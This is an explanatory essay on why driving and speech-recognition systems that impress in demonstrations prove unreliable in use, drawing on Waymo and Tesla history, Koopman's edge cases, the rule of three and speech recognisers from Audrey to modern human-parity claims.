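# Why driving and speech systems that shine in demonstrations fail on unrehearsed cases

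## What one successful run can and cannot show

Self-driving cars and speech recognisers both turn messy signals, such as camera images or sound, into output that people act on. Engineers have demonstrated speech recognisers in public since the 1950s and self-driving vehicles since the 1980s, and many of the demonstrations went very well. In a demonstration, live or filmed, the system runs under conditions its makers choose. Reliability is how rarely the system fails across all the conditions it meets in use, and engineers state it as a rate, such as failures per mile or errors per word. Good demonstrations have often come many years before reliable products.

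Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work at Tesla until 2022, recalled in his talk *Software Is Changing (Again)* (2025) that a friend at Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, took him for a ride in one of its cars in 2013. They drove for about half an hour on highways and streets around Palo Alto, California, and nobody had to intervene. He concluded that self-driving was "imminent because this just worked". A few months after the talk, he told Patel in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the ride was in "2014 or something like that". Either way, more than a decade had passed and he still did not consider the problem solved.

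His optimism had some basis. By August 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). But one perfect ride was not enough evidence to predict a date.

The ride showed that the car could drive through Palo Alto for half an hour without help. It was much weaker evidence of reliability, which can lag far behind capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in software agents, not cars. The paper tested 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, giving each the same tasks five times. Some tasks involved web research and file handling, and others simulated an airline's customer service desk. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy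 rose a good deal while reliability improved only slightly, and on the research tasks it barely moved.

The study's measure of consistency shows how a single score hides this. For each task, consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate over repeated attempts. It is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. Two agents can both score 80% but differ in consistency. If one passes the same four tasks out of every five on every attempt, its consistency is 1. If the other passes each task on four attempts out of five, its consistency is 0.36. Only the first agent's user can learn which tasks not to give it. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other work.

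How much reliability a system needs depends on whether a human supervises it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The same distinction applies in cars between driver assistance, where software steers and brakes while a human driver stays responsible, and driverless operation, where the car has no human driver.

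### How a demonstration can flatter a system

Google's car took an official test about a year before Karpathy's ride. *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* draws on the driving log and related e-mails, which Harris obtained under freedom-of-information law. On 1 May 2012 two Nevada officials rode through Las Vegas in a Toyota Prius running Google's software. Google had mapped the area and chosen the route, and the state had agreed to it. Google had also told the state that its cars did not operate in snow, ice or dense fog, a restriction that mattered little in Las Vegas in May.

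Google narrowed the task as well as the conditions. The route had no roundabouts, which the company described to the state as particularly challenging, and the officials also did not test railway crossings, unpaved roads or school zones. Bruce Breslow, then head of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, reasoned in an e-mail that Nevada could not fail an applicant over a traffic circle if the applicant had said the car could not yet handle one. His position is defensible, since regulators today approve driverless cars only for stated conditions, meaning particular roads, speeds, weather and hours. But the result becomes misleading when people repeat it without its conditions.

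Google's engineers also took control of the car twice during the 22-kilometre (14-mile) test. The car coped with a cyclist who weaved in front of it and a pedestrian who ran across the street. But at a road partly closed for construction, it switched back and forth between autonomous and manual modes and braked to a halt, and Chris Urmson, the Google engineer in the driver's seat, had to take over. According to the log, the car also needed help with some turns. Nevada issued the licence three days after the test, and the takeovers did not become public until 2014.

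Choosing the best take is a fourth way to make a system look more reliable than it is. In 2009 Google's founders challenged the first engineers on its self-driving project to drive ten 100-mile routes in California, each without human intervention. The team finished the first route by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010, and Waymo released the footage a decade later with *In the driver's seat* (2020). Such a challenge counts only the clean run on each route, not any attempts before it. A system that succeeds on half its attempts has a 97% chance of at least one clean run in five attempts, but only a 3% chance of five clean runs. To its credit, Waymo said when it published the films that demonstration videos are fun and that the real challenge is scaling to millions of rides.

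The audience may also not see the human help a system receives. Driverless fleets use remote assistance, in which off-site staff step in when the software is unsure, and Karpathy told Patel that an empty driver's seat is therefore "a little bit deceiving". He added that he had no inside knowledge of Waymo's arrangements, so his remark is a reason to ask how much help the cars get, but it doesn't establish the amount.

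Gill Pratt, who led Toyota's research institute, questioned what companies meant by "full autonomy". Ackerman interviewed him for *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy* in January 2017, when carmakers were showing self-driving prototypes at the CES trade show in Las Vegas. Pratt said most miles are easy enough to drive while daydreaming, but a few are very hard. When a company claimed full autonomy, he would ask whether it meant every area, at all times of day, in all weather and in all traffic. He said companies usually hedged. The phrase could describe a car alone in a dedicated lane, which is close to a train on rails, or one driving through Rome in the rain at the worst of the traffic.

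### Edge cases

Modern driving software is largely machine learning. Engineers collect examples of driving, and a program extracts statistical patterns from them. The hard miles are hard because examples of them are sparse, so the software's behaviour there is a guess. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, explains what counts as sparse in his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*.

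If every driving situation were a point on a chart, the training data would form clusters, such as one for dry days and another for wet days. The system will probably handle a new point inside a cluster, because it resembles situations the system has already met. A point outside the clusters is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the training data. Some of these points lie in the gaps between clusters. For example, a road that is damp after rain but has no puddles is neither dry nor wet, and the software may arbitrarily treat it as one or the other. Others, such as a frozen or flooded road, lie far from every cluster, and the system has nothing to extrapolate from.

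A third possibility is harder to deal with. Some conditions, such as oil or sand making a road slippery on a dry day, belong to the real-world mix that the training data is meant to represent but are so rare that the sample misses them. Koopman compares this to learning a lottery's payouts from a million tickets. The sample will almost certainly contain no grand prize, although the grand prize is the reason people play. He treats a severe crash as a similar case, with a loss in place of a prize, because it is very rare per mile but matters more than any other outcome.

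An unrehearsed case can consist entirely of familiar things, such as a stop sign, a pole and a pedestrian, which any good training set contains. If the pole is fixed in the ground and someone is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and drive on. If the pole is loose and a construction worker is holding it, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The car therefore needs to tell whether the pole is planted in the ground. A high-visibility jacket or a work zone would also be a clue, but the work zone may be round the corner.

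For Koopman an edge case is anything under-represented in the training data, whether or not people find it unusual. An ice cream truck in winter or a heavy parka in summer may qualify. His own team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had never been trained on scenes in rain or near construction. His definition helps rebut the common excuse that a failure does not count because the situation was rare. Koopman goes further and holds that, equipment faults aside, any mistake by a self-driving car is by definition an edge case. He concedes that some people object, and they have a point, because the term then fits every failure after the event and predicts none. It is more useful when limited to situations that someone could have found missing or scarce in the training and testing before the car met them.

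People meet edge cases too. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He had no prior example to draw on, but he slowed down because something looked off. The dog was up on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin for him to see. If he had driven between them, he would have dragged the dog away, and perhaps its owner too. He argues that machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident in such situations.

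### What a clean run rules out

A ride without failures still lets us estimate an upper limit on a car's failure rate. If a car fails at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it covers *n* miles without a failure is about e^(−*rn*). Setting that chance at 5% gives *rn* ≈ 3. So if a car has driven *n* independent miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety staff use the same rule when a side effect never appeared in a trial, because the absence of an event in a few thousand patients does not make its risk zero.

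Karpathy gave no distance for his ride, but half an hour at an average of 30 miles an hour is 15 miles. The rule then gives 3/15, or one failure every 5 miles. A car that bad would still complete a 15-mile ride without failure about one time in twenty. That rate is plausible even for a car that seemed perfect, because the same project's car had needed its engineers about once every 7 miles in Las Vegas. At the Las Vegas rate, roughly one 15-mile ride in nine would be free of failures. The car may well have improved by the time Karpathy rode in it, and Palo Alto may have been easier than Las Vegas, but one good ride could not show him either.

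The rule assumes independent miles, so fifteen passes over one rehearsed mile do not count as fifteen miles of evidence. Clean miles bound the failure rate only for driving of the same sort. According to the drug safety paper, the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, and the same is true of subgroups of miles. If a car has driven 3,000 clean miles, 30 of them at night and none in snow, the bound is one failure per 1,000 miles overall and one per 10 miles at night, and there is no bound for snow.

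Even a very long clean record proves less than it seems to. Pratt's worst case was a car that needs its driver once every 200,000 miles. An owner who changes cars every 100,000 miles has about a 60% chance of never having to step in, and will reasonably feel that the car can be left alone. But 100,000 clean miles cannot rule out an average of one failure every 33,000 miles. Pratt expected the problem to get worse as the cars got better, because drivers who are never needed stop being ready to take over.

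Failures are far more informative than successes, at least when nobody has picked them out. If a car fails once in a 15-mile ride, one can say with the same 95% confidence that it fails more often than about once in 300 miles, because a better car would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of failing in so short a trip. This holds only if the ride was fixed in advance. A clip of a robotaxi blunder that spread online because it was a blunder is as misleading as a demonstration chosen from the best takes. The fleet may have driven millions of miles around that moment, so the clip doesn't show how often it fails.

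### The long tail

The rule of three doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. Failures on the road come in very many kinds, each unlikely but together common enough to matter. Engineers call this pattern a long tail, or heavy tail, after the shape of its graph. It makes the natural plan of driving until something goes wrong, fixing the problem and driving on less effective.

Suppose a car fails only in rare situations. There are 10,000 kinds of these, and the car meets each kind once every 10 million miles on average, so it fails about once every 1,000 miles. A 15-mile ride would have no failures about 98.5% of the time, and nearly every passenger would be as impressed as Karpathy was.

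Suppose the company then drives 1 million test miles. The car meets about 1,000 rare situations, a few of them repeats, so the engineers see roughly 950 of the 10,000 kinds. If they fix all of these perfectly, about 9,050 kinds remain, and the car fails about once every 1,100 miles, which is a failure rate about 10% lower than before.

If the same starting rate had come from only 10 kinds of situation, each met once in 10,000 miles, each kind would have turned up about 100 times in the million miles, and the engineers could have fixed them all. Nobody could have told the two cars apart at the outset. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, makes the same comparison on a larger scale. Both cars start out meeting an unsafe surprise once in a million miles, and both drive a billion test miles. With 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times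 and, with luck, the engineers fix them all. With 100,000 kinds, testing uncovers 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. In a post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that a heavy enough tail of rare surprises could defeat the cycle of driving, failing and fixing altogether.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that each repair fixes only one kind of situation. A system that generalises well might learn to handle a sofa on the road from encountering a mattress. Patel made a similar argument to Karpathy, saying that current AI models come with some common sense, so a car need not train on every way a person might wave traffic down a road. Karpathy was not convinced that models get so much without specific training, and said they still have many gaps. If the 10,000 kinds fell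 into groups of ten, and fixing one kind also fixed the other nine in its group, the same million test miles would remove about 63% of failures instead of 10%, though there would still be a failure every 2,700 miles. The assumption can also be too optimistic, because repairs sometimes fail. Koopman suspects that bad behaviour is hard to remove from some newer systems, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor to steering.

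### The march of nines

In the interview with Patel, Karpathy explains the lost decade as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three, so each added nine cuts failures tenfold. He claims that each nine takes about as much work as the one before. A demonstration gets the first nine. He estimated that his team at Tesla got through two or three more in about five years, with more still to go.

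A success rate is meaningful only if its unit is stated. For 15-mile rides, a 90% success rate means one failure in about 140 miles, 99% means one in 1,500, and 99.9% means one in 15,000. The imaginary car with the long tail completes 98.5% of rides without a failure, just short of 99%.

That car also shows why each added nine of reliability might take the same amount of work. The figures below again assume that engineers fix how the car handles every kind of situation it meets in testing.

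| Test miles driven | Kinds of situation still unmet | Average miles per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 9,050 | 1,100 |
| 10 million | 3,700 | 2,700 |
| 23 million | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 46 million | 100 | 100,000 |

Each tenfold improvement takes another 23 million test miles, which matches Karpathy's rule of equal work per nine. The match is exact only because every kind of situation in the example is equally rare. On real roads, some are much rarer than others. Testing finds the more common ones first, and the rest take longer and longer to turn up. Equal work per nine is therefore an optimistic estimate of the test miles needed, unless simulation or better generalisation makes up the difference.

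Electrek's *Tesla's former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved*, a news report on Karpathy's 2025 talk, estimated that Tesla's driver-assistance software was then going a few hundred miles between critical interventions and would need to go tens of thousands to run without a driver. That is about a hundredfold improvement, or two more nines of reliability. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, drew a similar lesson from his company's history in August 2026, arguing that better AI alone would not get a company to safe driverless service at scale, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reported. Waymo has an interest in saying so, since a long development period favours the company that started first. Still, the claim fits the dates, as the project had finished its ten clean 100-mile routes in 2010, 16 years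 earlier.

Demonstrations still have some value, and Karpathy trusts some more than others. He trusts prepared ones least and those a visitor can interact with somewhat more, since the visitor may do something the makers did not plan for. Even after an interactive demonstration, he says, the actual product is still to come.

Each tenfold reduction in a car's failure rate also takes ten times as much testing to demonstrate, even when it takes no more engineering work than the last one. By the rule of three, a company needs 3,000 miles without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its car fails less than once in 1,000 miles. It needs 30,000 miles to show a rate below one in 10,000, and 300,000 to show a rate below one in 100,000. Showing that the car is less likely to kill someone than a human driver takes far more.

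## Early speech recognition on show: from spoken digits to Harpy, 1952–1976

Engineers can measure a speech recogniser's reliability far more easily than a car's. One person can read a thousand digits into a microphone in an afternoon and count the mistakes. The developers of some of the earliest recognisers therefore published error rates as well as giving demonstrations. Those rates held only for particular voices, words and rooms.

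### Audrey

In 1952 engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, built Audrey (short for "automatic digit recognition"), a machine that recognised the spoken digits from "oh" to nine. Time magazine reported that Audrey, connected to an ordinary telephone, flashed a numbered light for each digit.

A spoken vowel concentrates its energy at a few frequencies, called formants, which depend on the shape of the speaker's mouth and throat. According to *Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* (Biddulph, Balashek and Davis, 1952), Audrey's circuit split the sound into two bands, one below and one above 900 cycles per second, and counted how often the wave crossed zero in each. This gave a rough reading of the strongest frequency in each band. Over the course of a word, the two readings traced a path on a two-dimensional chart, and each digit had its own path. Audrey stored one pattern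 per digit and chose the one that fitted best.

Audrey got 97% to 99% of digits right when the engineers had adjusted its circuit to the speaker. Biddulph and colleagues wrote in their paper's summary that they could adjust the machine to any individual after some analysis of that person's speech, but that it could not do as well on a series of speakers without readjustment. Lindgren's 1965 survey for electrical engineers, *Machine recognition of human language*, reported that accuracy fell to 50–60% for a speaker to whom the machine was not adjusted.

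The difference matters more for whole telephone numbers than for single digits. If errors are independent, a machine that gets 98% of digits right will get a seven-digit number right about 87% of the time. A machine that gets 55% of digits right will do so about 1.5% of the time.

Lindgren's survey also shows why recognizers did so much worse with a new voice. Across 33 men and 28 women, the second formant of the vowel in "feet" ranged from 2,000 to 3,100 cycles per second, and that of the vowel in "fit" from 1,710 to 2,700. One person's "fit" can therefore look like another person's "feet". A single speaker's vowels keep a fairly fixed arrangement, so patterns taken from one speaker work well for that speaker.

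Bell Labs built a later version in 1958 that recognised the digits almost perfectly when adjusted to one person. Other speakers of the same sex could reach about 90%, but only by changing their voices to suit the machine. In 1955, Scientific American's *Ears for Computers* had mentioned "a little trouble" when Audrey listened to speakers other than one of its designers, which understated the problem, since its accuracy with them was 50–60%.

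### Shoebox

On 15 November 1961, IBM engineer William Dersch demonstrated the company's speech recogniser, named Shoebox for its size, to reporters in New York. He said "Seven plus three plus six plus nine plus five. Subtotal." The machine typed each item and printed the answer, 30, according to IBM's company history page *Speech recognition*. IBM then showed Shoebox on the *Today* television programme and at the 1962 world's fair in Seattle. The company still calls it the world's first speech-recognition system, although Audrey came nine years earlier.

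Shoebox recognised 16 words: the ten digits and the commands "plus", "minus", "subtotal", "total", "false" and "off". The operator spoke into a microphone, circuits sorted the sounds, and relays worked an ordinary adding machine. Dersch divided speech into "machine vowels", made with the vocal cords, and "machine consonants", made by air hissing through a narrow gap. He described each word by the order of these sounds and did not try to imitate human hearing. "Six" is a hiss, a voiced sound and another hiss, while "eight" is a voiced sound followed by a hiss. Other circuits separated words with the same order of sounds, for example by telling a strong hiss such as "s" from a weak one such as "f".

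With this design, Shoebox was hardly affected by room noise and could handle fast, slow and even sung words. It failed on whispers because it located each word by the start of the vocal-cord sound, which whispers lack.

*Shoebox*, Lane's guide to rebuilding the machine as a school project, quotes Time's 1961 report on its other limits. The machine could handle only "clear-spoken males", and the engineers still hoped to make it work for women and for people who mumbled. Dersch spoke gently and took care to finish his words. If a speaker said "fi'" for "five", as people do when they talk quickly, the machine did not recognise it. This was partly because "five" is a weak hiss, a voiced sound and another weak hiss, and without the last hiss it has the same outline as "four".

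Dersch thought improved versions might handle up to 10,000 word patterns. He counted it as a benefit that users would have to improve their pronunciation, since the machine responded to what they said, not what they meant. A careful engineer can pronounce words well enough in front of an audience, but a supermarket cashier, one of the users Time had in mind, might not keep it up through a working day.

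Press reports of the New York showing were restrained. Blakeslee (1961), in *'Shoebox' Translates Talk*, written for the Associated Press, said that practical uses were still far in the future, but he reported a correct sum and no error rate. Dersch's sum contains ten words, counting each "plus" and the "subtotal". By the rule of three, ten words without a mistake cannot rule out an error rate of one word in four, even for the inventor's own voice.

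### Pierce's letter and the reply

By the mid-1960s some researchers were discouraged. Lindgren reported that no machine could handle continuous speech, in which words run together, and doubted that one would appear before 1970. Engineers who had thought a solution was "around the corner" were leaving for other work.

John Pierce, a senior research manager at Bell Labs, attacked the whole field over this disappointment in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter published in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in 1969. He put accuracy at about 95% for small vocabularies and a few speakers, and a little higher for a single speaker, but saw no economically sound use for such systems. He compared most of the people in the field to "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers", and wrote that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor".

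*Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) also summarises Pierce's scientific argument. People hear much less of what others say than they think, and fill in the rest from memory and expectation. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreign speaker cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine could not recognise general speech without a native speaker's knowledge and intelligence. He added that the field was not gaining any basic knowledge, because what its researchers called experiments were merely experiences. Demonstrations of recognisers fit that complaint well, since the audience learns that the system worked once, but not why.

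There was already some evidence for the first half of Pierce's argument, that expectation is important. Lindgren describes a machine that Peter Denes and D. B. Fry built in 1959, which recognised four vowels and nine consonants. They gave it figures for how likely one sound was to follow another. Recognition of single sounds barely improved, but the share of whole words it got right doubled. The result also weakens Pierce's conclusion, because the improvement came from a table of probabilities, which is far from a native speaker's intelligence.

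Computer scientists at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory drafted a reply in November 1969. They granted that a machine would sometimes need to understand speech to type it correctly. But they argued that someone giving commands to a computer can say only a limited number of sensible things, and the program can know what they are. They therefore considered a restricted task a legitimate step, both useful in itself and a way to learn. They admitted that the best current result, 100 words at 95% accuracy, was not good enough, but they expected useful products for narrow purposes once computers were ten times faster and the programs had improved for a few more years.

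The reply also conceded that experimental results were often unclear, and that the experimenter was frequently to blame. It proposed that researchers plan their work to learn more than whether a method had worked.

Furui links Pierce's verdict to the end of speech recognition research at Bell Labs, which resumed some years later when Fumitada Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT. The letter may have confirmed a withdrawal that had already begun, since a leading speech researcher at Bell Labs told Lindgren in 1965 that the laboratory was not then working on a recogniser.

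### Harpy

The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) took the opposite view from Pierce. In 1971 it began a five-year speech understanding project and gave contracts to Carnegie Mellon University and two companies, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) and System Development Corporation (SDC), according to KubeDojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program*.

A study group led by the computer scientist Allen Newell had set targets in advance. Within five years, a system was to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. It could use up to about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. The group also listed the conditions that would make the task easier: cooperative speakers, a quiet room, a good microphone, slight tuning to each speaker, a narrow subject and an artificial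 grammar. Readers of the result could therefore see the conditions attached to it, which the audience for Shoebox could not.

Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT, reviewed the results in 1977. One system, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, met the targets. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and understood 95% of test sentences, which were requests for documents from a collection. Three men and two women spoke the sentences into close-talking microphones in a computer terminal room. Each had first supplied 20 to 30 sentences for tuning.

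Bruce Lowerre designed Harpy after comparing two earlier recognisers from the same university. As he explains in his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), it represented the language as a network in which each path was a permitted sentence. As the sound came in, Harpy pursued only a few of the best-matching paths and dropped the others, which greatly reduced the computing needed.

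The network also limited which word could come next. In a system that answers questions about travel, for example, only a place name makes sense after "What is the round-trip fare to". On average, Harpy's grammar allowed 33 of the 1,011 words in its vocabulary to come next.

A small calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that each wrong word has a 3 in 10,000 chance of matching the sound better than the right word does. With 30 words to choose from, 29 are wrong, and the right word is the best match 0.9997^29 of the time, or 99.1%. With 1,000 words to choose from, it is the best match only 74% of the time. Over a six-word sentence, the chance of getting every word right is 95% with 30 choices per word and 17% with 1,000, even though the sound matching is equally good in both cases.

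Picking one word out of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no answers, and picking one out of 30 takes about five. A grammar that narrows the choice from 1,000 words to 30 therefore supplies about five of the ten answers before the speaker has said the word. These figures are only illustrative, because some words are easier to confuse than others.

Harpy's rivals show the same effect, though less cleanly. Klatt compared the systems by the average number of next words that each grammar allowed.

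| System | Task | Permitted next words, on average | Sentences understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | Finding documents | 33 | 95% |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | Finding documents | 33 | 91% |
| Hearsay-II with a looser grammar | Finding documents | 46 | 74% |
| HWIM (BBN) | Managing a travel budget | 195 | 44% |
| SDC's system | Facts about ships | 105 | 24% |

The two Hearsay-II rows are the most informative because they come from one system on one task. Hearsay-II met the 10% error target when the grammar allowed 33 next words, but missed it by a wide margin when the grammar allowed 46. Erman and Lesser (1978), who helped to build the system, describe its September 1976 demonstration as successful, which is true only for the tighter grammar.

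Results from different laboratories are harder to compare. BBN's system had to handle something closer to natural English, so its 44% came from a harder test than Harpy's 95%. But grammar can't explain the whole difference, since SDC's grammar was tighter than BBN's and its system did worse. By the calculation above, a choice among 105 words would still give 83% of six-word sentences correct, but SDC's system got only 24%. Harpy probably also matched sounds better or searched more effectively. Because the tasks, speakers and grammars differed, nobody could say how much each factor contributed to its lead.

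Harpy's 95% also applied only to sentences that its network contained. If a user asked for a document in words outside the grammar, no path matched the request, however clearly the user spoke. Harpy could at best reject the sentence or return a permitted one that sounded similar. The important figure for a product would also account for how often people strayed outside the grammar, which a test made up of permitted sentences cannot measure.

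ARPA's project supports both sides of the 1969 dispute. Within seven years, the vocabulary grew from the 100 words of the Stanford reply to the thousand that Harpy recognized in connected speech, but Harpy relied on a restricted task. Pierce could answer that Harpy did not show that a machine could recognize as much without the restriction.

### Shared tests on unseen recordings

After 1976, American funding for this work dwindled. KubeDojo credits Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, with restarting it in the mid-1980s around shared evaluation, in which all the laboratories take the same test. The lack of a common test had been the main weakness of the 1976 comparison.

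The National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, ran the tests. Laboratories received a common set of recordings for building their systems, and NIST released other recordings only for the test. Each laboratory ran its recogniser on the test recordings and sent in the transcripts, which NIST scored in the same way for every laboratory. An early shared task had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, like Harpy's, but used questions about naval ships that more than 100 people had read aloud.

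The usual score was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a recogniser gets one word wrong and leaves out another in a ten-word sentence, its word error rate is 20%. Errors count even when the recogniser correctly guesses the speaker's meaning, so the measure is stricter than ARPA's 1976 measure. It also weights all words equally, although a wrong digit in a telephone number does more harm than a missing "the".

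Shared tests removed several ways a demonstration can make a system look better than it is. A laboratory could no longer choose its own speakers, write an easier grammar than its rivals or publish only its best attempt. In many of the tests, its system also had to recognise speakers whose voices had not been used to tune it, which had been Audrey's weak point.

Test results still depended on the recording conditions and the kind of speech. The organisers usually drew the training and test recordings from the same collection, so the test speakers were new but the microphones, subject and style of speech were the same. A low error rate on sentences read aloud in a quiet room was therefore evidence about how a system would handle similar recordings. In the 1990s the organisers moved on to recorded telephone conversations between strangers, and word error rates rose sharply.

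## Speech recognition at human level on test recordings, and with other speakers and rooms

Microsoft and IBM used word error rate, the usual score in NIST's shared tests, when they argued over whether machines had caught up with people. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

In the mid-2000s, the best systems stalled at a word error rate of about 15% on telephone conversations, according to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017). On 27 July 2006, Shanen Boettcher, a Windows product manager at Microsoft, dictated a letter to a pre-release version of Windows Vista in a live demonstration to financial analysts. Boettcher said "Dear Mom", but the software typed "Dear aunt" and then typed the spoken corrections into the letter, until the line read "Dear aunt, let's set so double the killer delete select all".

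Microsoft engineers blamed a bug that had set the microphone's volume too high, which distorted the voice before it reached the recogniser. They fixed it before Vista went on sale, so the failure is weak evidence of how well the finished product worked. But a test on sound files would not have caught the bug, because sound files bypass the microphone.

### The claim of human parity

Switchboard is a 1990s collection of telephone calls in which two strangers discuss an assigned topic. NIST's test from 2000 includes about two hours of such calls, with 40 speakers and 21,400 words. A second part of the test, CallHome, contains calls between friends and relatives who talk about whatever they like.

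Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4% on conversational speech. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced the figure to a "personal communication" and measured the rate themselves. They added the test calls, without comment, to the recordings Microsoft sent to a transcription company each week. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the result. The transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, while Microsoft's system scored 5.8% and 11.0%. The system's lead on Switchboard was about 21 words in 21,400, and Microsoft's researchers later said the difference was not statistically significant.

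IBM tried to verify the result and disagreed with it. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues had the company Appen choose three transcribers based on the quality of their past work. The three listened to each recording three or four times, and a fourth, senior transcriber checked their text.

| Transcriber | Errors on Switchboard | Errors on CallHome |
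|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's contractors, routine work (2016) | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system (2016) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking (2017) | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| IBM's system (2017) | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Much of the disagreement about how accurately people transcribe speech came from words the transcribers left out. On CallHome, Microsoft's contractors omitted the word "I" 73 times, and IBM's best transcriber omitted it 20 times. The Microsoft team had suggested that professionals under time pressure might skip words they were unsure of.

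IBM's comparison was also skewed, but in favor of the humans. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) points out that IBM's three transcribers knew about the experiment, and that IBM used the lowest of their error rates as the human figure. On Switchboard, IBM's system did slightly better than the weakest transcriber. On CallHome, all three transcribers beat the system by at least 2.5 percentage points, so the choice of transcriber doesn't change which side did better.

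IBM also gave a reason to distrust the Switchboard score itself. Of the 40 test speakers, 36 also appeared in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. This gave modern systems a milder form of the advantage Audrey had in 1952, when it did best with voices its engineers had adjusted it to. Saon and colleagues considered an error rate of about 8%, their system's average over several test sets, more realistic.

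In August 2017 Microsoft reported a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, equal to that of IBM's best transcriber. By then its researchers accepted that the human error rate depends on how much effort transcribers make. In 2016 and 2017, machines matched professional transcribers on calls between strangers, most of whose voices were in the systems' training data. On calls between friends and relatives, they matched only transcribers working at an ordinary commercial pace.

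### Other speakers

In 2020 a Stanford-led team tested speech-to-text services that people were already using, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*). The team cut recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans into short clips, 2,141 from each group, and matched the clips by the speaker's age and gender.

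The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service had the lowest error rates of the five, at 27% and 15%. Even its rate for white speakers was about three times the 5.1% of Microsoft's research system on Switchboard, though the commercial service and the research system are different software. Averages also understate the difference for users. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless, 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips produced useless transcripts.

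A recogniser of that period combined an acoustic model, which matched sounds to words, with a language model, which estimated which words were likely to come next. Either could have caused the gap. The team found that the services' vocabularies included 98–99% of the words spoken by each group. The companies' language models were private, so the team tested publicly available ones instead. These predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better overall, but did worse on constructions such as "he a pastor".

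The team then compared 206 pairs of identical phrases, such as "and my mother was a", spoken by Black and white people of the same gender and about the same age. The gap remained, with Microsoft's service making errors on 13% of the Black speakers' words and 7% of the white speakers'. Since the words were the same, the difference had to come from the sound. Koenecke and colleagues could not inspect the training data, but they inferred that the companies had probably trained their acoustic models on too little speech from Black Americans.

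The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so regional accents may account for part of the gap. Results from Rochester, New York, suggest that dialect was also important. The Black speakers there used few features of African American English, and their median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% of white speakers in Sacramento. A dialect that millions of people speak can still be an edge case, as the term is used for self-driving cars, if the training data contains little of it.

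### Dinner parties

Telephone callers speak directly into a microphone. In 2018 CHiME, a series of competitions in recognising speech in difficult conditions, used speech recorded from across the room. *The fifth 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* (Barker, Watanabe and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings of 20 dinner parties in real homes. At each, four friends cooked, ate and talked for at least two hours while six devices around the home recorded them. The friends also wore small microphones at their ears.

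The best system the organisers provided as a starting point for competitors had an error rate of 81.3% on the distant microphones and 47.9% on the worn ones. Distance added 33 points, but people talking casually and over one another were hard to transcribe even at close range. The task was easier than a real party in some respects, because the organisers gave the systems the start and end of each utterance and the speaker's name, and had banned television and commercial music.

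These figures do not show how much less accurate the machines were than people. The organisers' transcribers produced the correct text by listening to recordings from the microphones that speakers wore, so nobody had measured how accurately a person could transcribe the recordings from the distant microphones.

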